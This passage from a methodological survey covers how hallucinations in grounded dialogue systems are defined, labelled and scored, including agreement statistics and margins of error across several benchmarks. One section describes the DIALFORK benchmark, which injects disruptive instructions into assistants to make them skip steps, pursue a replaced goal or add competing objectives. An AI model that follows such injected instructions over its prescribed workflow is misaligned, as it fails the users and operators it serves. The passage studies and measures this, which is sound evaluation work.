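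The 2022 audit and both versions of BEGIN treat the personal remark as unsupported. In the first version of BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues accept that such remarks may be fine between people. But they count the remarks as hallucinations when they come from a system that is supposed to rely on a document, because they cannot be verified against the document.

*TRUE* doesn't count opinions and chit-chat as factual information, so they should not make a response inconsistent. But it doesn't apply this rule uniformly across its three dialogue datasets. It keeps the original labels of Q², a set of 1,088 responses by models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. From DialFact, it takes only responses with verifiable content. In BEGIN, an opinion counts as a hallucination, so *TRUE* labels it "inconsistent" when converting BEGIN's labels to its own.

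Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, argue that a chatbot that said only what its source supports would be less attractive to talk to. They propose setting aside the sentences that need no fact check before looking for hallucinations in the rest. For their dataset, DDFC, they split FaithDial responses into sentences and had three crowd workers answer up to three questions about each:

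1. Does the sentence only express agreement, disagreement or feedback? If so, it belongs to type (i).
2. Does it provide new information? If not, it belongs to type (ii), meant for suggestions and advice.
3. Is everything in it based on the speaker's own opinions, experiences, thoughts or feelings? If so, it belongs to type (iii), and otherwise to type (iv), objective information.

Only type (iv) needs a fact check. It accounted for 39.9% of the 1,317 sentences on which at least two workers agreed, so a system that checked only this type would skip about 60% of sentences.

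Some of those sentences do contain facts. In one published example of type (iii), the speaker says, "I don't know, but bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world", then draws a conclusion from it. Part of this sentence is not opinion, so it should have been type (iv). In another, the speaker says that their low back pain usually improves within a few weeks if they take it easy. This is a personal experience, but a reader with back pain could take it as medical information. The second question also works poorly, because many sentences without new information are not advice. For example, "Another interesting fact about the term Blond" was labelled type (ii).

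Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, use graded criteria instead of including or excluding opinions as a group. Their annotators first decide whether a sentence is a factual statement, which restates the context, or a cognitive statement, which adds an inference, explanation or evaluation. A factual statement is either faithful or invented. For a cognitive statement, annotators apply up to three criteria in order:

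- *Rational*: a reader could reasonably believe it, even without direct evidence in the context.
- *Grounded*: it follows logically from the context.
- *Unequivocal*: no other reasonable interpretation exists.

A statement that fails the first criterion is misleading. One that meets only the first is speculative, one that meets the first two is reliable, and one that meets all three is unequivocal. The criteria come from the law on circumstantial evidence, which requires inferences to follow from established facts and permits a conviction only if guilt is the only reasonable inference. For example, if the context states that a shop admits only people who are over 21 or accompanied by an adult, a reader can infer that the policy helps keep the shop's products from underage customers. A simple test for restated facts would wrongly reject this inference because the context doesn't state it.

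The order of the criteria seems to help annotators. They agreed on 96.2% of labels when they worked through the criteria and on 91.5% when they chose a category directly.

Applying each set of rules to the React Fiber response gives the following results:

| Scheme | Personal remark | React Fiber announcement | Response as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 audit | Unsupported | Supported | Partial hallucination |
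| BEGIN, first version | Hallucination | Entailment | Sentences rated separately |
| BEGIN, final version | Unsupported | Supported | Not attributable |
| AIS | Unsupported | Supported | Not attributable |
| TRUE's definition | Outside its scope | Consistent | Consistent |
| DDFC | No fact check needed | Fact check needed, and passes | Nothing to correct |
| CogniBench | Speculative | Faithful | Sentences rated separately |

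Most of these labels come from applying the published rules, not from annotators. The DDFC types are the published ones, and Kamei and colleagues give the response's existing FaithDial label simply as hallucination. The table also leaves out the suggestion to look at React Fiber, which a strict annotator could object to as well, because the audit lists advice among its types of unsupported content. The CogniBench result depends on who is speaking. It is reasonable to believe that a crowd worker has tried web development, but "misleading" would be more accurate if a chatbot made the same claim.

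The rule for what counts as a hallucination greatly affects the measured rate. Tang and colleagues generated dialogues with GPT-4 and had annotators label 2,516 sentences in 264 responses from them. Of the factual statements, 13.9% were invented. Of the cognitive statements, 62.2% were speculative and 2.6% were misleading, and the paper adds these to report a hallucination rate of 64.8%. But it also says that a fictional character whose main purpose is entertainment only needs to be rational. By that standard, only the misleading statements would count as hallucinations, and the rate would be 2.6%.

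For grounded dialogue, it is probably safest to count opinions as unsupported and record them separately, as the audit does. About half of the hallucinations in the human Wizard of Wikipedia responses involved Disclosure, so excluding opinions could lower the rate considerably. If annotators never record the opinions, readers can't add them back later. With the second layer of labels, readers who don't object to opinions can still estimate the lower rate.

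### Why "partial" is less informative for long answers

The 2022 audit gives one label to each whole response. AIS annotators do the same, and treat a response as unattributable if any part of it is unsupported. Labeling whole responses is quick and doesn't require dividing the text. It works well for typical Wizard of Wikipedia replies, which are one or two sentences long, but less well for the longer answers that language models now write.

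A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose each sentence is either fully supported or fully unsupported, and each has the same probability p of being supported, independently of the others. For a response of n sentences, the probabilities of the labels are:

- Entailed: pⁿ
- Full hallucination: (1 − p)ⁿ
- Partial hallucination: 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9, the shares change as follows:

| Sentences in the response | Entailed | Partial hallucination | Full hallucination |
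|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | Almost 0% |

The writer is equally reliable in every row, but the share of partial hallucinations rises from zero to about two thirds. The label also becomes worse at distinguishing between models as responses get longer. At ten sentences, a model with p = 0.7 would produce 97.2% partial hallucinations and one with p = 0.5 would produce 99.8%, although the second makes far more unsupported statements. Real sentences are not independent, and many mix supported and unsupported content, so these percentages are only illustrative. But ten sentences is a realistic length, since the responses in CogniBench average between nine and ten.

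Labelling each sentence solves much of this problem, because researchers can then report what fraction of the content is supported and still derive a label for the whole response. *TRUE* does this for several summarization datasets by counting a summary as consistent only if all its sentences are. Labelling by sentence is more work for annotators, who still have to read each sentence in context, because a sentence like "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles" means little without the one that names the album.

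### Marking the exact words

Annotators can also highlight only the words that are wrong. This should give the most detailed information, but annotators often highlight different words for the same error. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which people marked hallucinated spans in language models' answers. Some annotators marked only the main noun, while others marked the noun phrase or the entire sentence. In one case, the final annotation covered only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer". Annotators also disagreed about whether to include brackets and percentage signs.

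Liu and colleagues tried a different method on 150 of these answers. They asked 40 participants to correct the answers, using either Google or GPT-4o to check facts, and recorded every change. Each answer received four independent rewrites, and any text that a participant deleted counted as a hallucination. To measure agreement on a token (a small unit of text), let n be the number of annotators and k the number who marked or deleted it. The agreement is then

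a = 1 − k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)/2),

which is the share of annotator pairs who made the same decision. On average, it was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting. Rewriting also identified more text. All participants deleted the same 157 tokens per answer on average, whereas all the original annotators had highlighted only 30.

The comparison somewhat favours rewriting. The measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, and two people who each delete most of an answer will agree on most of its tokens whatever their reasons. Unanimity is also easier to reach among four participants than among as many as six annotators, as in Mu-SHROOM.

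Participants may also delete a sentence that was not a hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that the film had won the Palme d'Or. The participant corrected the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* but became false once the title changed.

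Participants in this experiment had to check facts about the world because the answers were not based on a supplied text. Highlighting might be more consistent when the source is a single sentence. FaithDial would allow a similar analysis for dialogue, since it pairs thousands of original responses with corrected ones.

### Exchanges and whole conversations

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, which introduced the AuthenHallu benchmark, uses a larger unit, the exchange, which is a user's query and the model's response. Its 400 conversations come from a collection of a million real conversations between users and 25 language models, held between April and August 2023. The researchers kept English conversations with exactly two exchanges, excluded topics that mainly involved writing stories or code, then grouped the rest by topic and took the conversations closest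 to the centre of each group. The sample is therefore typical of those topics but not random, so its hallucination rate does not directly estimate the rate in everyday use.

Most of these conversations have no snippet to check against, so the categories describe whether a response conflicts with the user's input, its context or facts about the world. One user asked how to make amphetamine and received a general description of the drug, which counts as an input-conflicting hallucination even though the description may have been accurate. Under the audit's scheme, a supported reply that ignored the question would be uncooperative and would count towards the entailment rate.

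Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.591 for whether a hallucination was present. The lead annotator settled their disagreements. One annotator then labelled the other 200 conversations alone, so the agreement figure covers only half of the benchmark.

Of the 800 exchanges, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination. The hallucinations conflicted with facts in 157 cases, with the input in 85 and with the context in only 9. When the unit is the whole conversation, the rate is 40.8%, since 163 of the 400 conversations contained at least one hallucination. Each conversation had two exchanges, so 88 conversations must have had hallucinations in both and 75 in just one. If hallucinations occurred independently in the two exchanges, about 53% of conversations would have contained at least one.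 Hallucinations instead tended to occur in the same conversations, a pattern researchers can see only if they record which exchanges belong together.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DiaHalu*, label entire conversations. They had two copies of ChatGPT 3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other and collected 1,103 dialogues with an average of about seven rounds. Researchers in linguistics and language processing labelled each dialogue, marked where the hallucination occurred and assigned one of five subtypes:

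- *Non-factual*: a claim that does not match the facts.
- *Incoherence*: a conflict with the input, the context or the model's own earlier statements.
- *Irrelevance*: content unrelated to the topic of the conversation.
- *Overreliance*: an answer to something unanswerable, because the model trusts a false context.
- *Reasoning error*: any mistake in a dialogue about a mathematical problem.

Annotators found hallucinations in 43.2% of the dialogues, with rates of 46.4% for knowledge-grounded conversations and 37.6% for casual chat. Fleiss' kappa was 0.88, but the annotators had discussed and corrected inconsistent labels before the statistical analysis, so the kappa is probably higher than it would have been without those discussions.

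The subtypes cover problems that an annotator who sees only one reply and its snippet could miss, such as a model contradicting something it said four turns earlier. The disadvantage, as with "partial", is that one bad turn out of seven gets the same overall label as seven bad turns. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by also recording the location.

A conversation can go wrong even if every statement in it is true. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, study this in assistants that are supposed to follow a prescribed workflow. They describe a workflow as W = (S, A, δ, O), where S is the set of stages in the conversation, A the set of actions available to the assistant, δ the rule that selects the next stage from the current one and the user's input, and O the objective. They distinguish four types of "procedural hallucination" by which of these components are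 altered:

| Type | What the assistant does | Example when a user wants to book an apartment viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow identity corruption | Follows a different workflow | Starts a search for apartments and asks for a budget |
| Step selection policy corruption | Skips, repeats or reorders steps | Announces a booking before the user has chosen an apartment |
| Goal replacement | Pursues a different objective | Tries to interest the user in co-living |
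| Conflicting system constraints | Adds an objective that competes with the original one | Keeps asking the user to confirm details |

For the benchmark, two language-model agents simulated 2,134 conversations that followed the workflow. Each conversation was then rerun 16 times, with the assistant given one of four types of disruptive instruction at one of four points. Including the originals, this produced 36,278 conversations.

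Thirty people made 526 judgements on 428 of the conversations, some of which had more than one judge. Like AIS annotators, they received information in stages. They first rated from 0 to 100 how well the assistant followed the workflow, without knowing whether anyone had altered the conversation. They then read a description of the disruptive instruction, said whether the assistant had carried it out and marked the turn where it began. Finally, they learned the true starting point and judged the turns before it.

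The blind ratings were higher when the disruption began later. For the first three types in the table, they averaged 14, 19, 41 and 58 at the four starting points, from earliest to latest, compared with 94 for unaltered conversations. Ratings for conflicting constraints changed much less, from 59 at the first point to 70 at the last, because the assistant still went through the required steps. When annotators had confirmed a problem, they placed its start on the right turn in 67% of cases and within one turn in 77%. A label for the whole conversation would not have recorded where the problem began.

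Annotators confirmed the true instruction in 91% of altered conversations. Burdisso and colleagues also included false descriptions to check that people weren't simply agreeing. Annotators accepted 8% of these when the conversation was unaltered, but 45% when it had been disrupted in some other way. They could reliably tell that an assistant had left its workflow, but were less reliable at rejecting a wrong account of how. Annotators using BEGIN's first set of labels also found the broad judgement easier than the finer one.

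## How agreement between annotators is measured

The label definitions leave room for judgement, so researchers usually have several people label some of the same responses and compare the results. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of annotator pairs who gave a response the same label. Raw agreement is hard to compare across studies because people would sometimes agree even if they labelled at random. For example, if two people each labelled a random 90% of responses as hallucinated, they would agree about 82% of the time. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this chance agreement.

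### The two formulas

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) gives the form that many of these measures share:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

For Fleiss' kappa, suppose that n annotators label each of N responses, and that nᵢⱼ of them give response i the label j. The calculation is then:

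- Agreement on response i: Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))
- Observed agreement: P̄, the average of Pᵢ over all responses
- Share of label j among all the labels given: pⱼ = Σᵢ nᵢⱼ / (Nn)
- Chance agreement: P̄ₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²
- Kappa: κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

Pᵢ is the share of annotator pairs who agree on a response. If two annotators choose "entailed" and a third chooses "generic", one pair out of three agrees, so Pᵢ is 1/3. The category shares pⱼ are squared because two labels drawn at random from the whole pool both belong to category j with probability pⱼ².

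Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. *MentalMARBERT* (2026), which applies both measures to Arabic text about mental health, gives the formula as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered labels and a fixed number of annotators, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. They differ only by a small correction for sample size, which works out to α = κ + (1 − κ)/(Nn) for N responses and n annotators. With 200 responses, two annotators and a kappa of 0.89, alpha would be about 0.0003 higher.

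Alpha is more flexible in practice. It allows the number of annotators to vary between items, and with ordered labels it can treat two ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart. Both features were useful for the dataset in Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), where most of the chatbot answers to medical questions had between two and eight annotators, who rated each answer's accuracy on a three-point scale.

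### A worked example from the 2022 audit

For the two students who labelled 200 human responses from each dataset, Dziri and colleagues report kappas of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 on CMU-DoG and 0.83 on TopicalChat. They don't report raw agreement, but a reader can estimate it from the label shares, which Dziri and colleagues list in full in the FaithDial paper. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 5.3% of responses were generic, 19.7% full hallucinations, 42.3% partial hallucinations, 24.1% entailed and 8.5% uncooperative. Chance agreement is therefore

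0.053² + 0.197² + 0.423² + 0.241² + 0.085² ≈ 0.286.

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the raw agreement:

P̄ = P̄ₑ + κ(1 − P̄ₑ) = 0.286 + 0.89 × 0.714 ≈ 0.92.

The same calculation for all three datasets gives:

| Dataset | Most common label | Chance agreement | Kappa | Implied raw agreement | Implied disagreements in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Partial hallucination, 42.3% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 92% | About 16 |
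| CMU-DoG | Full hallucination, 61.4% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 91% | About 17 |
| TopicalChat | Full hallucination, 46.8% | 0.32 | 0.83 | 88% | About 23 |

The students agreed almost equally often on Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG. Kappa is lower on CMU-DoG mainly because most of its responses have the same label, which makes agreement by chance more likely. If the labels on CMU-DoG had been distributed as they are on Wizard of Wikipedia, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.88.

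These estimates assume that the published shares match the two students' pooled labels. The shares may instead describe the final labels, after the students had settled their differences, but this would hardly matter. The formula multiplies any error in chance agreement by 1 − κ, so at a kappa of 0.89, an error of 0.05 changes the implied raw agreement by only about half a percentage point.

### Scores reported for grounded dialogue

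The table lists the main agreement scores for labels that compare a dialogue response with its snippet, and the scores for VRM, the audit's second layer of labels.

| Study | Annotators | Responses compared | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 audit, Wizard of Wikipedia | Two students with a linguistics background | 200 | Five | κ = 0.89 |
| 2022 audit, CMU-DoG | The same students | 200 | Five | κ = 0.85 |
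| 2022 audit, TopicalChat | The same students | 200 | Five | κ = 0.83 |
| 2022 audit, Wizard of Wikipedia | Three crowd workers per response | 500 | Five | κ = 0.75 |
| 2022 audit, VRM labels | The students | 200 per dataset | Six | κ = 0.72 to 0.78 |
| 2022 audit, VRM labels | The crowd workers | 500 | Six | κ = 0.61 |
| BEGIN | Three per response | About 12,000 | Three | α = 0.7 |
| AIS, Wizard of Wikipedia | Five trained annotators per response | 200 per system | Attributable or not | α = 0.79 |
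| Q² | Three of the paper's authors | 100 | Consistent or not | κ = 0.853 |

The Q² dataset comes from Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, who built it to test an automatic metric of the same name.

It is safer to count the agreement scores in FaithDial and the audit as one measurement. In FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues report kappas of 0.75 for the five labels and 0.61 for VRM, from three workers and 500 responses. The audit reports the same kappas and the same numbers of workers and responses. The descriptions differ slightly, since the audit describes a labelling task, while FaithDial describes workers who labelled responses as they edited them. Neither paper says that the figures come from the same exercise, but two separate exercises would be unlikely to match so closely.

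The FaithDial paper calls both values "substantial", following Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. Such scales are only a rough guide because they don't account for the number of labels or how often each is used. The VRM scores are also hard to interpret because a response can have several VRM labels, and the audit doesn't explain how its kappa treats those responses. One option is to treat each VRM type as a yes-or-no decision and calculate a separate score for it. *Multi-Label Agreement* gives the chance agreement for such a decision as pⱼ² + (1 − pⱼ)².

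A small difference in kappa can also mean a large difference in how often annotators disagree. If chance agreement is the same, the rate of disagreement is proportional to 1 − κ, so it more than doubles when kappa falls from 0.89 to 0.75.

### When one label is rare

The AIS results show how much the label shares can matter. On Wizard of Wikipedia, Rashkin and colleagues found 93% raw agreement about whether a response was interpretable and 88% about whether it was attributable. The alphas were in the opposite order, at 0.60 and 0.79. Nearly all of the responses were interpretable, so annotators would often have agreed on that question by chance. (The attribution figures don't quite fit together. With two labels, chance disagreement is at most about 50%, so 88% raw agreement should give an alpha of no more than about 0.76. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of ratings.)

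The effect is stronger in the medical data. Cecil and Freedman divided each answer into sections, and annotators decided whether each section with a claim contained an error. In 10,859 of the 13,217 pairs of labels, both labels were "no error". Both were "error" in 313 pairs, and the labels differed in 2,045. Raw agreement was 85%, but only about 10% of the labels were "error", so chance agreement was about 82% and alpha was 0.15.

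Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language processing, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1. If there are two labels and q is the share of one of them, kappa calculates chance agreement as q² + (1 − q)², which approaches 1 when either label is rare. AC1 calculates it as 2q(1 − q), which approaches 0 in the same case.

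The choice of agreement statistic can greatly change the result. In *SimInter* (2026), three graduate students judged whether interview transcripts supported 105 claims about the tastes of simulated film viewers. With the labels merged into two groups, supported at least in part and not supported, AC1 was 0.89, but Fleiss' kappa for the same judgements would be about 0.23. One pair of students had a raw agreement of 93.3% but a Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label shares, of only 0.20. The published percentages imply that both students accepted 97 claims, both rejected one, and they disagreed on seven. Their kappa therefore depends almost entirely on the eight claims that at least one of them rejected.

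AC1 can be high even when annotators rarely agree on which sections contain errors, so it isn't simply the better measure. For Cecil and Freedman's section labels, AC1 would be about 0.81, yet when one annotator marked an error, another marked the same section only 23% of the time. The low alpha reflects this disagreement, which matters to anyone using the labels to test an error detector. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites Vach and Gerke's caution that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and doesn't repair the original estimate.

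The audit largely avoids this problem because none of its five labels covers nearly all of the responses, but later audits may not. If a system hallucinates in only 3% of its responses, kappa could be low even when raw agreement is very high, and it would depend on a handful of responses. An audit of such a system should also report raw agreement and the count for each label.

### Agreement on each label

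A single kappa also doesn't show which labels annotators confuse. The students disagreed on about 8% of the Wizard of Wikipedia responses. If all these disagreements were between full and partial hallucination, they wouldn't affect the overall hallucination rate, but if all were between partial hallucination and entailed, the rate could differ by up to eight percentage points depending on whose labels the researchers used. The audit gives only overall kappas, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

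A simple measure for one label is the number of times both annotators chose it, doubled and divided by the total number of times either of them chose it. If both chose the label for a items, and they used it n₁ and n₂ times in total, then

agreement on the label = 2a / (n₁ + n₂).

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) contains enough detail for this calculation. Two annotators compared 70 clinical claims by language models with the quotations meant to support them. One of the published tables repeats another's heading, but its totals match the two annotators:

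| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2: full support | Annotator 2: partial support | Annotator 2: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial support | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Overall kappa was 0.853, with 91.4% raw agreement. The formula gives 94% agreement on full support, 91% on partial support and 80% on "neither". Partial support was therefore not especially hard to label here. The figure for "neither" is uncertain because each annotator used that label only seven or eight times.

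In *SimInter*, partial support was the main source of disagreement. With the original four labels, raw agreement between pairs of students ranged from 46% to 70%. In 32% of all comparisons, one student chose "supported" and the other chose "partially supported". These cases make up about three quarters of the disagreements. Agreement on partial support could have been at most about two thirds.

*SimInter* attributes the disagreement to its instructions, which didn't specify how much evidence a claim needed to be fully supported. One student labelled only 24.8% of claims as supported, while the other two did so for 41.9% and 68.6%. The strictest student seems to have looked for nearly the same wording in the transcript, while the others accepted paraphrases. The students had no practice round that could have revealed this difference. Because the labels are ordered, the researchers also calculated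 a weighted kappa, which penalizes confusing neighbouring labels less than confusing opposite ones. Weighting raised the scores for the three pairs of students from 0.19–0.43 to 0.40–0.52.

These results suggest that people can agree on partial support if the instructions are clear and the evidence is short. They don't show how reliable the audit's "partial hallucination" label is. In *SimInter*, partial support includes claims that are stronger than their evidence, but an annotator using the audit's questions might call the same claims full hallucinations.

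Researchers can also calculate kappa separately for each label or pair of labels. *PolERo* (2026), a study of evasive answers by Romanian politicians, does both. When annotators judged how clear a reply was, kappa was 0.98 between clear replies and clear non-replies but 0.85 between clear and ambivalent replies. Six of the nine evasion labels had a kappa above 0.6, including "partial/half-answer", while "deflection" had the lowest. Reporting the same figures for the audit would take little extra work and would show whether "uncooperative" and "generic" are as reliable as "entailed".

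### Shared errors and discarded disagreements

Two annotators can agree because they have learned the same mistake. The audit's students trained through "rigorous discussions" with Dziri and colleagues, and wrote justifications for their ratings of 50 samples. This is a sensible way to make labelling consistent, but if the discussions established, for example, that repeating the other speaker's point counts as unsupported information, both students would apply that rule whether or not it was a good one. Their kappa therefore shows that two people with the same training could apply the labels consistently, but not whether two strangers could do so with only the published definitions.

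The choice of annotators can greatly affect agreement, even when the instructions are fixed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of the same task, and the researchers attribute most of this variation to team membership rather than to the texts. The audit's student kappas all come from a single pair of annotators.

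There is some direct evidence that annotators make the same errors. In the AIS study, annotators had an alpha of 0.76 with each other on the question-answering dataset QReCC, but only 0.54 with an expert consensus. In the medical data, all first-pass annotators agreed on 77% of the sections with claims, and they agreed that there was an error in only six of these. Cecil and Freedman then sent medical experts 834 sections, including hundreds that only a language model had flagged. In about 70% of the comparisons, the expert found an error where a first-pass annotator had found none.

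The experts were an imperfect standard too, as they disagreed on 19% of the 114 sections that two of them judged. The sections were chosen because something suggested an error, so the 70% doesn't apply to the whole dataset. Still, these results show that unanimous annotators can overlook the same thing, although this should happen less often with replies and snippets as short as those in Wizard of Wikipedia.

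Agreement also depends on which responses remain in the dataset. BEGIN used the majority label of three annotators and excluded responses that received three different labels. This is reasonable for a benchmark that needs one correct answer per response, but it removes the cases that people found hardest to classify. Dziri and colleagues report that individual annotators had a precision of 96.4% against the majority label. That figure is inflated because each annotator's vote helped determine the majority, and at least two of the three annotators match it on every remaining response.

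The way Honovich and colleagues selected responses for Q² probably made agreement easier too. They skipped consistent responses that were only chit-chat and chose inconsistent ones whose text seemed clear and coherent. They also labelled the other system's reply in each of the same conversations, so only part of the final dataset was selected this way. The annotators whose agreement they measured had also designed the task.

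Other procedures resolve disagreement before anyone sees the final label. For their long-context benchmark, Chen and colleagues began with two annotators per sample, added two more if they disagreed, and added another two if there was still no clear majority. They later used a statistical model to remove annotators who performed poorly. The extra votes probably produce better labels than a single person would, but a user who sees only the final label can't tell whether the first two annotators agreed or six were needed. Removing annotators who often differ from the rest will also tend to raise agreement, even when the rest are wrong.

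### Disagreement as information

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, but some responses can reasonably be read in more than one way. The best evidence for this is from outside dialogue. It comes from SHROOM, a competition to detect hallucinations in machine translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024, *SemEval-2024 Task 6*). Five people labelled each of 4,000 outputs, answering yes or no to whether it contained only information supported by a reference text. They split three to two on 29–32% of the outputs, depending on the part of the dataset.

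One disagreement between annotators depended on what "cigarette" means. Some people take it to mean tobacco unless told otherwise, while others use it for anything smokable. More careful reading wouldn't resolve this difference.

Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the three-to-two splits. If every output had one obvious answer and each of the five annotators independently got it wrong with probability e, the chance of such a split would be 10e²(1 − e)². To produce splits on about 30% of outputs, e would have to be about 0.22, so annotators would be wrong more than a fifth of the time. Mickus and colleagues checked 200 labels from ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could find a plausible reason for every one. But they also caution that five people per output are too few to rule out chance differences in who labeled it. A stronger test would have new groups label the same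 outputs and check whether they split on the same ones.

Detectors can be hard to evaluate using only the majority label. The best systems in the SHROOM competition matched that label on 81–85% of outputs. A system that was always right when at least four annotators agreed, and guessed at random on the other 30%, would score 85%. The best systems may not have behaved this way, but ambiguous cases can limit accuracy against a majority label. SHROOM therefore also measured the correlation between a system's estimated probability of hallucination and the share of annotators who labeled the output a hallucination. The highest correlation was 0.77.

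*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further and argues that when the uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of annotators' labels is the ground truth, and researchers should train models to predict it instead of a single label. If 60% of people considered a dialogue response entailed, the dataset would keep that percentage. This makes sense for the cigarette case but less for Cecil and Freedman's missed errors, where a large share of "no error" labels may only mean that the error was easy to overlook.

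The distribution is also hard to estimate with so few annotators. If 60% of a large population would call a response entailed, the share in a random group of five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points would take about 24 annotators per response. Small groups can still help identify which responses cause disagreement and estimate how common such responses are across a dataset. Rashkin and colleagues, who used five annotators per response for AIS, suggest separating unanimous cases from those that may be inherently ambiguous.

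Asking annotators to mark when they are unsure is a less expensive way to identify difficult cases. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing hallucinations through several steps of text generation, annotators labelled claims, quoted the evidence they used and could mark themselves as unsure. Agreement was lower on the claims they marked. The quotations let a researcher check whether two people read the same passage differently or one of them never found it. *VeriTrail* used the majority label for 81% of its 560 claims and one author's label for the rest, in some cases because the annotators had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions. It recommends that future studies include label distributions as well as single labels.

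## What the audits found and what 200 items can show

Even perfectly consistent labels describe only the responses in the sample. The 2022 audit used about 200 responses for each combination of dataset and writer, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that most responses in three popular datasets were hallucinated and that models trained on them made the problem worse. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is true of only some of the models.

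### The rates in the 2022 audit

The two students labelled human responses from the training part of each dataset and model responses from the test part. The model responses came from GPT2, DoHA and CTRL, each fine-tuned on the dataset it was tested on. The models generated responses by nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set value, here 0.6.

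| Dataset | Writer | Full hallucination | Partial hallucination | All hallucination | Entailed and cooperative | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Human | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| | GPT2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| | DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| | CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% | 2.5% |
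| CMU-DoG | Human | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 13.2% |
| | GPT2 | 75.5% | 6.0% | 81.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| | DoHA | 62.5% | 10.0% | 72.5% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% |
| | CTRL | 62.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 13.5% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| TopicalChat | Human | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% | 22.9% | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| | GPT2 | 70.5% | 8.5% | 79.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| | DoHA | 53.0% | 25.0% | 78.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
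| | CTRL | 48.5% | 16.7% | 65.2% | 12.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The generic share for each model is the remainder after subtracting the shares of the other labels. All three models date from the GPT-2 period, so these rates are not estimates for current systems.

Human speakers hallucinated at similar overall rates in the three datasets but in different ways. When they hallucinated in Wizard of Wikipedia, they usually mixed their own remarks with something from the snippet, whereas in CMU-DoG more than nine in ten hallucinations used nothing from it. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT2's overall rate was 19.2 points higher than the human rate, and its rate of full hallucination was more than three times as high, so it mostly did not use the snippet.

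The paper's text mistakenly describes the 19.2-point rise as a rise in full hallucination, but its table gives it as the rise in the overall rate. Full hallucination rose by 46.3 points, and partial hallucination fell by 27.1. The text has the same error for the other two datasets, giving rises of 15 and 15.1 points when full hallucination rose by 14.1 and 23.7.

### The margin of error for a single rate

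If a random sample of n responses has a share p̂ with some label, the usual 95% interval for the true share is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For the human responses in Wizard of Wikipedia, p̂ is 0.62 and n is 200, which gives a margin of 6.7 percentage points and an interval from 55.3% to 68.7%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way from repeated samples would contain the true rate.

The size of a dataset hardly affects how precise a sample from it is. A sample of 200 is about equally precise for Wizard of Wikipedia, which has 82,722 grounded responses in its training set, and TopicalChat, which has 292,215. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

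Dziri and colleagues say that more than 60% of the responses in each dataset are hallucinated. The intervals for Wizard of Wikipedia and TopicalChat extend down to about 55% and 57%, so the students' samples show that more than half of the responses are hallucinated but don't quite establish the 60% figure. Crowd workers later found a higher rate on Wizard of Wikipedia. None of the intervals accounts for errors that both students made.

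The formula breaks down for rare labels. Only 0.5% of the human responses in TopicalChat were uncooperative, which is a single response. The formula gives an interval from −0.5% to 1.5%, and a negative share is impossible. Wilson's interval is a better choice here. With z = 1.96, it is

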